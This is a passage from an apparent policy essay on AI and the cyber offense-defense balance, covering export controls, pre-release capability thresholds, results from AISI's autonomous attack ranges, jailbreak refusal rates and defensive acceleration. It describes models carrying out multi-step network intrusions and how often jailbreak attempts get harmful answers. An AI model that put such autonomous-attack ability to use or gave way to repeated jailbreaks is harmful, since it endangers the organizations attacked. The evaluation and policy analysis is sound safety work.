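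Part of the dispute is factual. The signatories say that GPT-5.5, other Claude models and even a Chinese model could reproduce the research behind the order, and that Fable therefore gave attackers no special advantage. This is the marginal-risk argument from the debate over open weights, applied to a closed model. The government could have answered it by publishing a test that other models failed.

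The Commerce Department withdrew the order on June 30, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* (2026). Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the letter ended the license requirement for exports and for "deemed" exports (giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States). Anthropic began restoring access the next day.

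If Anthropic had been able to check every user's nationality, it could have obeyed the order without cutting off Americans. The order would then have been much better at preserving an American advantage over other states. But it would have only partly met the signatories' objection, because defenders in allied countries would still have lost both models.

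## Mandatory testing before release and what capability tests leave out

The Commerce Department restricted Fable 5 without publishing any test of what the model could do. Supporters of mandatory testing want models tested before developers sell them or publish their weights. In the July reply on open weights that Anthropic published, Dario Amodei asked for mandatory tests of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports a similar demand from Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman from New Jersey, who says voluntary testing can't replace government review.

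Spelled out, the argument has five steps:

1. Some models can give attackers abilities that could cause severe harm.
2. Nobody can recall published weights, and even a closed model can do damage before its developer notices the misuse.
3. A test can reveal dangerous abilities before release.
4. Developers in a race with each other may test too little, or release the model anyway.
5. The law should therefore require a test, and safeguards for any model that scores above a set level.

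The set level in step 5 is a capability threshold, used in place of the offense-defense balance. The test measures what a model can do for an attacker. It accounts for defense only through the protections that testers build into the target, so the score doesn't show what happens once real defenders respond.

### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

Developers already use such thresholds voluntarily. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two for cybersecurity:

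- **High:** The model "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". It does so either by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets" or by automating the discovery and exploitation of "operationally relevant vulnerabilities".
- **Critical:** With suitable tools but no human help, the model can build working zero-day exploits "of all severity levels" against "many hardened real-world critical systems". (A zero-day exploit uses a flaw that the software's maker doesn't know about.) A model also qualifies if it can devise and carry out "end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" when given only a broad goal.

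A High model needs safeguards before release, and a Critical one needs them during development as well. OpenAI set the High level because removing those bottlenecks "may upset the current cyberoffense-cyberdefense balance". The balance explains why the threshold exists, but to call a model High, OpenAI only has to show what the model can automate, not that the balance has moved.

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on August 7, said the company could not rule out the Critical level for its unreleased model Astra. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) placed Astra at Critical, the company's first model to get that label. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench. Because it might have seen the software flaws in that benchmark during training, OpenAI also tested it on 20 flaws disclosed more recently, and experts tried it on a hardened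 browser and a hardened operating system. Astra produced working attacks on both.

Results from an outside firm are more mixed. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes challenges on real software and hardware at four levels of difficulty. Astra succeeded on 63% of the Easy challenges, 30% of the Medium and 39% of the Hard, compared with 14%, 15% and 17% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved an Elite challenge. These results are consistent with the Critical label, because OpenAI's definition requires success against "many" hardened systems without giving a number. Applying the label therefore depends on judgement as well as scores.

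Other thresholds are defined differently. Amazon's concerns material uplift beyond publicly available research and existing tools. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks developers who sign it to manage "systemic risks", including cyber offense. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes the cyber offense risk as enabling large-scale, sophisticated attacks, for example by significantly lowering barriers for malicious actors or increasing their impact.

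These definitions could classify a new model differently if it only matches what attackers can already download. It would still be High under OpenAI's definition if it could automate the operations that definition covers. It might fall below Amazon's threshold, and under the third definition, it would hardly lower barriers that earlier models had already lowered. None of the three requires measuring what defenders gain from the model.

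### How AISI's cyber ranges work

Britain's AISI runs some of the most detailed public tests of hacking ability. Its cyber ranges are simulated networks in which a model must carry out a whole attack. Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, explains that AISI built them because capture-the-flag challenges were too simple and unrealistic and represented defensive monitoring poorly.

"The Last Ones", the 32-step range described above, starts after the attacker has gained access to a company's network and ends with full control of it. AISI counts how many steps a model completes and how many runs it finishes. A second range, "Cooling Tower", simulates a 7-step attack on an industrial control system.

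In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. It finished in 3 of 10 runs and averaged 22 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that by May a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 runs and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10. With so few runs, chance could explain the difference between 3 and 6 on The Last Ones, but no model had finished Cooling Tower before.

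The test networks had no active defenders and imposed no penalty for actions that would set off alarms. AISI concluded in April that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended systems once someone had given it access, but couldn't say for sure whether it could attack well-defended ones.

Passing a capability test is good evidence that a model has an ability, but failing is weak evidence that the model lacks it. The April version of Mythos Preview failed Cooling Tower because it got stuck in the ordinary office computing part of the range, so the result showed little about whether it could attack industrial equipment. A model might also fail because it had too little computing power. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, AISI's paper on the two ranges, found that each doubling of the computing power used in a run improved performance by about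 the same amount, and the researchers saw no plateau.

### The hardened range of December 2026

AISI then built a harder target called "Zero Energy". Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes it as the simulated network of a research company, with separate zones for office work, administration and research. The network has endpoint protection (software that watches individual machines for signs of attack), and its builders didn't plant a route for the attacker to find. The models had to take administrative control of the research zone.

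Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to the end, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. At 95% confidence, GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes are compatible with a true success rate as low as 78%.

AISI published a long list of caveats:

- It had switched off the models' safeguards.
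- No security team, human or AI, responded to the attack.
- One important set of Windows protections was off for technical reasons, and the systems lacked the latest patches.
- The network was small and had no cloud services, real users or leftover old equipment.
- A mistake in the setup let the models reach internal systems from the start, though without login credentials.

Some of these made the attack easier than a real one, but the lack of old equipment probably made it harder. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that the simulated network may be more secure than many real company networks. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI as calling the results "a floor, not a ceiling". AISI thinks bigger budgets or human guidance could improve them.

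Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British agency that helped review the range, said the result doesn't prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organization or evade a capable security team. He also thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of British company networks on their own. The test alone can't support that judgement, which Haigh based partly on the security practices the NCSC commonly finds in real companies.

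### From a test score to damage

Haigh's judgement illustrates how much one has to add to a test score to conclude anything about harm. The full inference has five steps, and a pre-release test covers only some of them.

| Step | What one needs to know | Covered by a test before release? |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Whether the model can carry out the attack | Yes, under the conditions tested |
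| Access | Whether attackers can get the model and make it help them | Partly |
| Attackers' uptake | How many attackers use it, how often and against whom | No |
| Defenders' response | How fast defenders prevent, detect and stop attacks | Partly |
| Damage | What the successful attacks cost | No |

Two models with the same capability can differ greatly in who can use them. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports skeptics' argument that GPT-5.5 was on par with Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks. But the public could use GPT-5.5 but not Mythos Preview, so their similar scores had different implications for attackers.

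Developers can test refusals before release. In OpenAI's tests with jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of harmful cyber requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who tried 20 times would have an 83% chance of getting at least one answer. That overstates the danger, since one answer isn't a complete attack and OpenAI may notice the attempts. Access to an open model is easier to predict because its refusals hardly matter.

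No test of the model can measure uptake. According to Mathur, AISI noted that a real attacker would also have to get into a network first and avoid or outpace the people watching it. AISI didn't measure how much the models could help a human attacker, so Zero Energy doesn't estimate this uplift.

Defenders' responses can even make harm fall while the test score rises. Suppose a model takes control of 60% of unwatched networks, and security teams stop half of its intrusions before any damage. Of 1,000 attempts, 300 do damage. A new model then succeeds on 80% of unwatched networks, but the teams use it too and now stop three-quarters of intrusions, so only 200 of 1,000 attempts do damage. A law with a threshold of 70% would class the new model as dangerous and the old one as safe. That classification might still be right, because attackers may try more often when their work is easier. If they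 made 2,000 attempts with the new model, 400 would do damage, though its test score would still be 80%.

### What Amodei's tests could settle

Amodei wants tests to do more than trigger safeguards. He wrote that questions such as whether broad access helps defenders more than attackers "should be empirically answered by rigorous pre-release testing". Researchers could answer part of this question by giving attackers and defenders the same model in a simulated network and comparing the results with runs in which only one side had it, or neither.

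Such an experiment would estimate the four breach rates in the earlier example of 10,000 organizations, though only for a simulated network and the kind of teams that took part. But the outcome in that example also depended on how many organizations used the model and how soon. No experiment before release can measure either, because both depend on budgets, staff and purchasing decisions at thousands of organizations.

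A staged release could supply some of this information. A developer can give a closed model to selected defenders and count how many patches they install before deciding whether to widen access. Developers of open models can do the same by first offering the model through their own servers. Z.ai's two-week delay for GLM-5.3 gave partners enough time to find flaws but was too short to show how quickly most users would install the fixes. Even a longer trial couldn't measure attackers' uptake, because they wouldn't have the model yet.

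Amodei adds that testing would have to be global to be effective, so even the Chinese government would have to take part. A test required only in the United States couldn't stop a Chinese lab from publishing a dangerous model, though it could give American defenders warning if testers got the model early enough.

### Trials that measure defense

Some evaluations look at defensive work. *When AI Leaves the Lab* (2026), by the British technology department (DSIT) and the NCSC, notes that tests in artificial environments give a limited understanding of the real world, and describes government work on using frontier models for defense. *Putting frontier AI to the test* (2026) gives the design of what appears to be the same trial. For a month, teams used models of the same generation as Mythos and GPT-5.5 to scan code belonging to nine government organizations, so they could fix flaws before attackers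 found them. The teams did not simulate attacks on networks.

AISI has also tried several leading models on defensive work. One of them found a misconfiguration that an attacker could exploit only by chaining five independent steps. AISI's engineers could follow the steps but thought a routine review would probably have missed the problem. Every model found something worth patching, so even defenders without access to the best model could benefit.

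These trials are closer to real defense than a cyber range is, because they involve real systems and people who can repair them. But they mostly measure how well AI finds flaws, rather than the later work of checking alerts and installing patches, which is harder to speed up, according to the National Academies consultation. The trials also had no attackers, so they can't show how many intrusions the repairs prevented.

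A fuller test would run the same range with and without a security team, and with and without AI for that team. Comparing the runs would show how much the defenders gained. AISI said in April that it planned ranges with active monitoring, endpoint detection and real-time incident response. Zero Energy had the endpoint protection but still no team to respond, so it tested whether the models could get past fixed defenses, not whether they could beat defenders who notice an intrusion and change the network during the attack.

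### The case for a threshold anyway

Supporters of thresholds can accept all of this and still have a good reply. A regulator has to decide before release, when capability is the part of the chain it can observe best. A threshold is useful if it picks out the models that deserve more care, even if it doesn't predict damage, and capability is a reasonable guide to which models those are.

The reply is strongest when crossing the threshold leads to precautions that make sense whether the model helps attackers or defenders more. After the August 7 warning, OpenAI tightened the protection of Astra's weights, isolated its test environments and paused internal work that didn't meet the new standard. Even someone who expects Astra to help defenders more has reason to want its weights protected from theft. By the substitution test, the case for these measures doesn't depend on how the balance is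 defined.

The case for mandatory testing is weaker when crossing the threshold leads a developer or government to keep the model from defenders. OpenAI released Astra on September 3, but limited its most advanced cyber functions to a small group at first, and warned that the safeguards could slow or stop legitimate security work. Whether such limits are justified depends on how much attackers would have gained from wider access and how much defenders lost without it. An attack test can help estimate the attackers' gain, but not the defenders' loss.

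A fixed threshold can also become outdated. Haigh expects open models with cyber abilities comparable to Astra's to appear in 2027. After that, withholding a closed model of the same strength would do less to stop attackers, even though its test score hadn't changed. The threshold could also turn out to be too high, if attackers quickly adopt a model below it and cause a lot of harm. Someone has to compare the threshold with what happens after release and move it if necessary.

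### What American proposals would require

President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026, sets up only voluntary tests, in which developers can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it. Three bills would make testing mandatory, and they differ in what triggers the requirement.

| Bill | Who examines | What triggers it | What the government could do |
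|---|---|---|---|
| American AI Security Act (November 2026) | National Security Agency (NSA) | First release of a covered model, or release after a substantial modification | Generally make release depend on following the NSA's recommendations |
| FRONTIER Act (July 2026) | Independent organizations licensed by the government | Mainly what a system can do | Suspend or restrict development in case of "imminent catastrophic risk" |
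| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (2025) | Department of Energy | More than 10²⁶ computing operations in training | Block release and fine developers who don't comply |

Gottheimer's American AI Security Act comes closest to Amodei's proposal and specifically covers abilities that could enable serious cyber threats. MeriTalk reports that the NSA would have 30 days for testing, with a possible extension of another 30. If the government missed the deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. The NSA would have enough time to run an existing range, since the median run of GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy took 15.4 hours, but not to build a new one if the old ones have become too easy. AISI needed five months to design, build and secure Zero Energy, and the models solved it the first time AISI used it.

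The bill's second trigger, a substantial modification, matters because a model can improve under the same name. For example, the newer version of Mythos Preview finished Cooling Tower, which the first version could not do. A law that required testing only at first release would miss such changes.

The FRONTIER Act focuses more on companies than on individual models. The licensed organizations would assess developers' practices and how developers respond to risks they detect, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Developers would also have to report safety incidents, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). Those reports would come after release and could supply some of the evidence about uptake and damage that a pre-release test can't. They would probably contain more information about closed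 models, whose developers can see misuse, than about open ones.

The Risk Evaluation Act, from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, bases its testing requirement on computing operations, which a developer can count without testing the model. Under a capability trigger, the developer would have to test a model to find out whether the law requires a test. But computing power is only a rough guide to hacking ability. GLM-5.3, for example, improved greatly on GLM-5.2 without a new base model.

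None of these bills is law. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) predicts that the incoming Democratic majorities will press for rules on frontier models, but says divided government makes their scope and timing uncertain. The bills also differ in how easily officials could correct a bad threshold. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that the Hawley–Blumenthal bill would let the energy secretary propose a new definition of the systems it covers, but Congress would have to approve the change by joint resolution. AISI's latest estimates put doubling times in months, so the threshold could be out of date well before Congress voted on a new one.

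## Defensive acceleration and the long-run balance

Restricted access and mandatory testing both try to keep dangerous abilities away from attackers. Defensive acceleration tries to make those abilities less useful by speeding up the technologies that protect people. Its supporters care most about the long-run equilibrium, where the balance settles once both sides have fully adopted a technology. Their argument has three steps:

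1. Some technologies help defenders more than attackers.
2. With enough investment in those technologies, the balance will end up favoring defense.
3. Governments, companies and donors should therefore pay for them now.

Most of the disagreement is about step 2, because "enough" may be more than many defenders will ever spend.

### Buterin's case

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, made the best-known case for this strategy in his essay "My techno-optimism". Fortune (2023) described the essay as a response to a manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. Buterin shared much of Andreessen's enthusiasm for technology but didn't think the pursuit of profit would lead people to build the right kinds. He called his alternative d/acc, which stands for decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration (Buterin, 2025, *d/acc*).

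He explains the name by imagining what happens without each part. People who want decentralized technology but don't care about defense will speed up attacks as well. People who want defense but don't mind central control may end up with surveillance, and he thinks the central authority is often the source of the danger. People who try to hold technology back can succeed for a while, but whoever cheats will get ahead.

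Buterin therefore cares about more than the number of breaches. He thinks free societies do best where defense is easy, since people who can't protect themselves end up ruled by whoever is strongest. Two policies could each halve the number of successful attacks, one by giving every computer safer software and the other by letting a single agency inspect all internet traffic. Someone who measures the balance by breaches should rate them equally, but Buterin would favor the safer software.

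The objection to the 2023 essay that he found most compelling came from critics in the AI safety community. They said his plan might work if strong AI were fifty years away. But if human-level AI is three years away and superintelligence another three, they argued, defenders won't finish in time, so governments also have to slow down the dangerous technologies.

In his 2025 follow-up, Buterin accepted much of this. If timelines are that short, he would support legal liability for harm done with AI. If that proved too weak, he would want a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two. Industrial AI chips would stop working unless three international bodies signed an approval every week, and the bodies could approve only all the chips or none of them.

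He calls both measures stopgaps, because in five years a laptop will probably be able to do what takes a supercomputer today. They are meant to buy time for better defenses, including computer security. So even the strategy's best-known advocate has a separate plan in case the long-run balance arrives too late.

### Finding flaws and preventing them

Several cyber programs fit this strategy, whether or not the people running them use Buterin's label. DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, ran the AI Cyber Challenge from 2023 to 2025. Teams built systems that had to find flaws in widely used open-source software and patch them without human help. The organizers planted flaws in the code so they could score the results.

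In the final round in August 2025, the seven competing systems together found 54 planted flaws and patched 43 of them. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted and wrote patches for 11. DARPA put the average cost of a task at about $152. Team Atlanta, led by researchers from Georgia Tech, won the $4 million first prize.

The contest systems patched about 80% of the planted flaws they found, so AI can do much of the work of repairing flaws as well as finding them. But the patches only had to satisfy the organizers. Outside the contest, a volunteer maintainer may have to find time to review a patch, and users such as hospitals then have to install it. Most of the delay in the open-source programs run by Anthropic and OpenAI came at these later stages. The finalists also agreed to publish their systems, so attackers can use the parts that find flaws.

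Other efforts try to prevent flaws. Much old software is written in C or C++, which let a program read or write outside the memory set aside for it. Attackers can use these memory errors to run their own code. Memory-safe languages such as Rust block most of them automatically. Rewriting old software by hand is slow, so DARPA's TRACTOR program pays for tools that translate C into Rust, and researchers have proposed letting AI do the whole job. Translation can't fix every flaw, though, and if a C program never checks the user's password, a faithful Rust version won't either.

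In formal verification, a developer writes down exactly what a program must and must not do, and a computer checks a mathematical proof that the code complies. For example, a bank could prove that its payment software never lets anyone withdraw more than their balance. Such proofs once took experts so long that few companies used them. Bankless (2026) covers a May 2026 post in which Buterin argues that AI will make these proofs common, and that AI and formal verification together will help developers release secure open-source code.

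Buterin adds that proofs can rest on unstated assumptions and fail to capture the ways people attack real systems. The bank's proof would still hold if a thief with a stolen password emptied an account, because he would withdraw no more than the balance.

These programs differ in how clearly they meet Buterin's standard that a tool should be naturally better at protecting than destroying. A proof or a rewritten program helps attackers little, but a flaw-finding tool helps both sides, so it favors defense only if defenders search earlier or more thoroughly and then fix what they find.

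### Why more investment can help attackers first

Garfinkel and Dafoe's 2019 paper gives the most precise version of step 2. They start with a country that builds a wall along half of its border, which an invader can go around. A wall along the whole border costs twice as much but is far more than twice as useful. A type of investment that is nearly worthless at a small scale can therefore be decisive at a large one.

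In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, they apply this idea to zero days, flaws that attackers know about and defenders don't. Suppose a system has N flaws, and the two sides put in enough effort to find A and D of them. Attackers then hold this many zero days on average:

zero days = min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) ÷ N

In words, it is the number of flaws attackers find times the share that defenders miss. The "min" is there because nobody can find more flaws than exist. The model assumes that the two sides search independently, that nobody adds new flaws during the search, and that each unit of effort finds the same number of flaws until none are left.

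When both sides search only a little, they rarely find the same flaws. Almost everything attackers find is something defenders missed, so more searching by both sides gives attackers more zero days. The security researcher Eric Rescorla argued in 2005 that, for this reason, finding and fixing flaws does little to stop attackers. Garfinkel and Dafoe's model gives the same result when effort is low. But the number of flaws is finite, so as defenders get closer to finding them all, fewer are left for attackers alone to find.

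The pattern holds only if defenders can eventually cover everything, which isn't possible in every kind of conflict. Garfinkel and Dafoe's counterexample is a warship that shoots down incoming missiles. If both sides double their missiles, about twice as many get through, however much they spend. The ship can't surround itself with a solid wall of interceptors, because they would get in each other's way.

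AI matters in this model because better tools have the same effect as extra effort by both attackers and defenders. Garfinkel and Dafoe thought the short-run effect was ambiguous. More searching helps attackers at first, but different automated tools may also find the same flaws, which helps defenders. They thought the long-run balance would decisively favor defense if defenders could find large majorities of their flaws faster than new ones appeared. They didn't predict whether or when defenders would reach that point.

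### A simplified model with 100 flaws

A simplified version with invented numbers makes the pattern easier to see. A system has 100 flaws, and attackers and defenders each independently find a share x of them. Attackers find 100x flaws, and defenders have missed a share 1 − x of those. If defenders fix everything they find, attackers are left with:

usable flaws = 100x(1 − x)

Now suppose that users never install 30% of the fixes. A fix then protects them only 70% of the time, and the formula becomes:

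usable flaws = 100x(1 − 0.7x)

| Share each side finds (x) | Usable flaws if users install every fix | Usable flaws if they never install 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9 | 9 |
| 0.3 | 21 | 24 |
| 0.5 | 25 | 33 |
| 0.7 | 21 | 36 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 33 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 30 |

If users install every fix, the number of exploitable flaws peaks when each side has found half of all flaws, then falls to zero by the time each side has found them all. If users skip 30% of fixes, the number peaks at about 36, when each side has found about 71% of flaws, and is still 30 when each side has found them all. That final 30 is more than three times the starting number, and better search tools can't reduce it because defenders already know about every flaw.

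The speed of the change also matters. If x rises steadily from 0 to 1 over ten years and users install every fix, attackers have about 17 usable flaws on average. Completing the same change in five years would halve the total exposure, even though the peak would come sooner, which is a good argument for acceleration. But if users skip 30% of the fixes, attackers have about 27 usable flaws on average during the change and 30 from then on, so acceleration only brings the worse situation forward.

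Attackers and defenders can improve at different rates. If attackers find a share a of 100 flaws, defenders find a share d, and users install every fix, attackers can use 100a(1 − d) flaws. When both shares are 0.5, attackers can use 25 flaws. With a still at 0.5, the number falls to 15 if defenders have already reached 0.7 and rises to 35 if defenders are still at 0.3. This is why Buterin insists on the word "differential", and why a head start such as Project Glasswing can help even when attackers are sure to catch up.

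Preventive work can reduce flaws without first passing through the middle of the table, where attackers have the most usable flaws. If rewriting a program in a safer language removes 70 of the 100 flaws before anyone searches, attackers never have more than 7.5 usable flaws, provided users install every fix to the rest. At every value of x, attackers have fewer than they would without the rewrite. But the rewritten program protects only people who install it, so old versions still in use keep their flaws.

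### The evidence from 2026

Mozilla and Anthropic, in its posts on Claude Mythos Preview, expect defenders to have the advantage in the long run. Their main evidence is the number of flaws the model has helped find, including 271 in Firefox. The National Academies consultation more cautiously suggests that AI may eventually favor defenders.

Firefox is close to the best case for this view. Mozilla controls the code, employs people who can repair it, and can send the new version automatically to most users, so both x and the share of installed fixes in the model are high. The result is good evidence that a well-equipped software maker can repair many flaws quickly.

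The count of 271 flaws doesn't show how close Mozilla is to finding them all, because the total could be 300 or 10,000. Researchers could estimate the total by comparing two independent searches, much as biologists estimate a lake's fish population by marking some fish and checking how many turn up in a second catch. Suppose one team finds 60 flaws and another finds 50. If 30 are on both lists, the second team found half of the first team's flaws, so it probably found about half of all flaws, and the total is about 100. If only 3 are on both lists, the estimate would be about 1,000.

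The comparison would underestimate the total number of flaws if both teams used similar models, because the models might find the same easy flaws and miss the same hard ones. Published counts of flaws would be much more informative if developers also reported how many an independent search had found. If new discoveries fell steadily even though defenders searched just as hard and with better models, that would be another sign that they were running out of flaws to find.

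There is some evidence that different models find the same flaws. Schneier, in *How Dangerous Is Anthropic’s Mythos AI?*, writes that the company Aisle reproduced Anthropic's published results with smaller, cheaper models. That would shorten any head start, but by Garfinkel and Dafoe's reasoning it would also help defenders who fix the flaws they find, because attackers' models would tend to find flaws that have already been fixed.

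Suppose the searches overlap so much at x = 0.5 that defenders find 80% of the flaws attackers find. If users install every fix, attackers have 10 usable flaws left, compared with 25 if the searches were independent. But if users skip 30% of the fixes, attackers have 22 left, and the figure at x = 1 is still 30. Aisle's result is also only weak evidence of overlap, since reproducing a known result is easier than finding it in the first place.

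### Defenders who can't afford to search everywhere

The clearest argument against a long-run advantage for defenders is in *Tipping the Scales* (Withers, 2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Withers agrees that AI has so far helped defenders on balance but gives three reasons why this might change.

The cost of running the best models can favor attackers. Older security tools were cheap enough to run everywhere, but the most capable AI often needs a lot of computing power for each task. Suppose a thorough search costs $1,000 per system, and a company has 5,000 systems with different software. Searching them all once costs $5 million, while an attacker can search 50 of them for $50,000. If 2% of the systems have a flaw the model can find and exploit, the attacker has about a 64% chance of finding at least one.

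A company that can't afford to search all its software for vulnerabilities is, in Garfinkel and Dafoe's terms, a defender that never covers its whole border. Lower search prices don't necessarily help, because they also let attackers search more systems. The company gains a lasting advantage only when it can afford a complete search, and new models that search better but cost more could keep a complete search unaffordable.

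The best reply is that many organizations run the same software, so its maker can search for flaws once on behalf of all of them, as Mozilla does with Firefox. Google has also used AI to find a flaw in the database software SQLite, which its developers fixed before the code reached users. Like restricted access, though, this doesn't help with custom software or badly configured machines.

Withers also expects AI to automate whole attacks, from choosing a target to doing damage. Sophisticated operations now take months of planning, and removing that delay would make them more useful in war. Finally, he argues that attackers can start using an imperfect tool years before careful defenders can. A criminal may not care if an AI system crashes one machine in twenty, but a hospital can't let that system repair its equipment.

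He thinks the advantage will vary from tool to tool and that policy can influence it. He doesn't conclude that attackers will win, but his argument does show that better models alone may never bring defenders to the right-hand side of Garfinkel and Dafoe's curve.

### Organizations that patch slowly

Many organizations don't use the defenses they could afford. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, by Benjamin Murphy and Twm Stone, calls them trailing-edge organizations. They run old software, have few security staff and are slow to install patches. The paper cites a British government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, 40% used two-factor authentication, which requires something in addition to a password, and 19% had given staff any security training in the past year.

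Murphy and Stone think this neglect was partly rational. Breaking into a company used to take skilled people, and there were far more vulnerable companies than skilled attackers, so a small manufacturer could reasonably expect to be left alone. If AI does most of the work of an attack, even attacks that bring in little money become worthwhile, and the manufacturer can no longer expect that.

The usual theory leaves this group out because it assumes that defenders notice the risk and invest in response. In the model above, suppose the manufacturer finds or fixes only a tenth of its flaws, whatever happens. As the share of flaws that attackers find rises from 0.1 to 1, the number they can use rises from 9 to 90 and never falls. Global spending on security, which the consulting firm Gartner expected to reach $213 billion in 2025, doesn't help the manufacturer if the money is spent by other companies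 on their own security.

Better attack tools also raise the standard such companies have to meet. Murphy and Stone point out that copying what today's best defenders do won't be enough, because attackers will exploit flaws sooner. A company that finally adopts a two-week patching policy gains much less from it if attackers have working exploits within two days.

Supporters of defensive acceleration can reply that these organizations don't need to do the work themselves. They can move their email and files to a large provider, or buy software that updates itself. This is probably their best option, since it makes their security depend less on the one person who looks after their computers. But it also concentrates control in a few large companies, which Buterin wants to avoid, and it does little for a factory whose machines only work with one old version of Windows.

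### New code and attacks on people

Garfinkel and Dafoe's model leaves out new flaws, but developers add them all the time, sometimes while fixing old ones. In a review, Lohn expects AI to give defenders more products to protect, and more complex ones. Defenders may then fix more flaws every year without getting closer to fixing them all.

Suppose developers add 10 flaws a month and defenders remove 25% of the existing ones each month. The number of flaws settles at 40, where the 10 removed each month match the 10 added. If AI doubles the amount of new code, and the number of new flaws with it, but also lets defenders remove 50% a month, the number still settles at 40. Attackers would have as many flaws to look for as before, even though defenders were working twice as fast.

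The number of flaws falls if new code contains fewer of them. If a safer language cuts the additions from 10 a month to 5, and defenders still remove 25% a month, the total settles at 20. Developers can get a similar benefit by having AI search code for flaws before they release it. The long-run case for defense is therefore strongest where AI writes safer code than people do, rather than just more code.

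Even perfect code wouldn't stop attacks on people. Garfinkel and Dafoe left phishing and other kinds of deception for future work, and it isn't obvious that defenders can ever cover every way of deceiving people. Phishing may be more like their missile example. Suppose a filter blocks 99% of fraudulent emails and 1% of the people who receive the rest are fooled. Ten thousand emails then produce one victim, and a million produce a hundred, even though the filter still blocks the same share.

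Technology can limit the damage from deception. Some companies give staff a small hardware key that works only with the real website, so an employee fooled by a fake site can't give an attacker the means to log in. This blocks one common trick, but attackers can still persuade someone to transfer money or install a program. Buterin treats the general problem of deception separately, as "info defense", because people often disagree about who is attacking whom. We can learn little about progress in info defense from evidence that software is becoming safer.

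### Whether the balance corrects itself

Some people expect the balance to recover without much help from governments. *A Theory of Equilibrium in the Offense-Defense Balance* compares fears of a massive shift toward attackers to past predictions that the world would run out of oil. Those predictions went wrong partly because high prices encouraged people to find more oil and use less of it. Security could work the same way, because the more attackers steal, the more it pays to stop them.

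Companies do react like this, but late. Murphy and Stone report that companies typically increase security spending sharply after a successful attack, so losses are part of how the correction works. The correction is also too weak. A company that leaks its customers' data rarely has to pay for the harm to them, so it will spend enough to protect itself but not everyone who depends on it.

In *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism* (2023), Michael Nielsen, a researcher at the Astera Institute, raises the same problem about d/acc. He admires Buterin's essay but notes that it doesn't explain what would make people pay for enough defense. Safety is largely a public good, meaning that people benefit whether or not they contribute, so markets supply too little of it. A volunteer who repairs a widely used program may protect millions of users and earn nothing.

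In his 2025 follow-up, Buterin offers two answers, better public funding and liability. For funding, he proposes that juries compare pairs of projects and judge which contributed more to a given result, while competing AI models extend those judgements to thousands of other projects. That could send money to the obscure programs that popular software depends on. Liability would extend to the owners of equipment that an AI hacks and uses to cause a catastrophe, which would give factory owners who could previously ignore security a reason to care about it.

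Liability would affect organizations that are slow to patch more directly than research funding would, but it would give them a motive to patch without giving them the staff or money to do it. It would also come too late if an organization went bankrupt after the first large attack. Both are reasonable responses, but they need governments or donors to act, so they don't support the view that the offense-defense balance will correct itself.

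History is only modestly reassuring about the long-run balance. Maxwell Tabarrok, a blogger, has argued that the offense-defense balance rarely changes much, because the rate of deaths from war shows no long-run trend. *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”* replies that deaths in conflict don't measure the balance. Nuclear weapons, for example, made it far easier to destroy a city, but fear of retaliation may have kept the number of deaths down. It also argues that the logarithmic scale of the chart Tabarrok cites makes the death rate look more stable than it was. A century without a trend can also include several terrible years, which is a further problem for applying the argument to cybersecurity.

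### Policies for the transition period

Someone can believe that defenders will win eventually and still expect great harm during the transition. How much harm is acceptable depends partly on how heavily one weighs later benefits, and partly on when the equilibrium arrives and how many defenders it protects. Some policies make sense only if the equilibrium arrives soon and protects many defenders.

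| Policy | Must the equilibrium come soon? | Must it reach slow patchers? |
|---|---|---|
| Give everyone the strongest flaw-finding tools now, on the ground that defenders win eventually | Yes | Yes |
| Leave security spending to the market | Yes | Yes |
| Pay for safer versions of widely used software | No | No, but it helps more people if they install them |
| Help small organizations install fixes | No | No, since this is one way to reach them |

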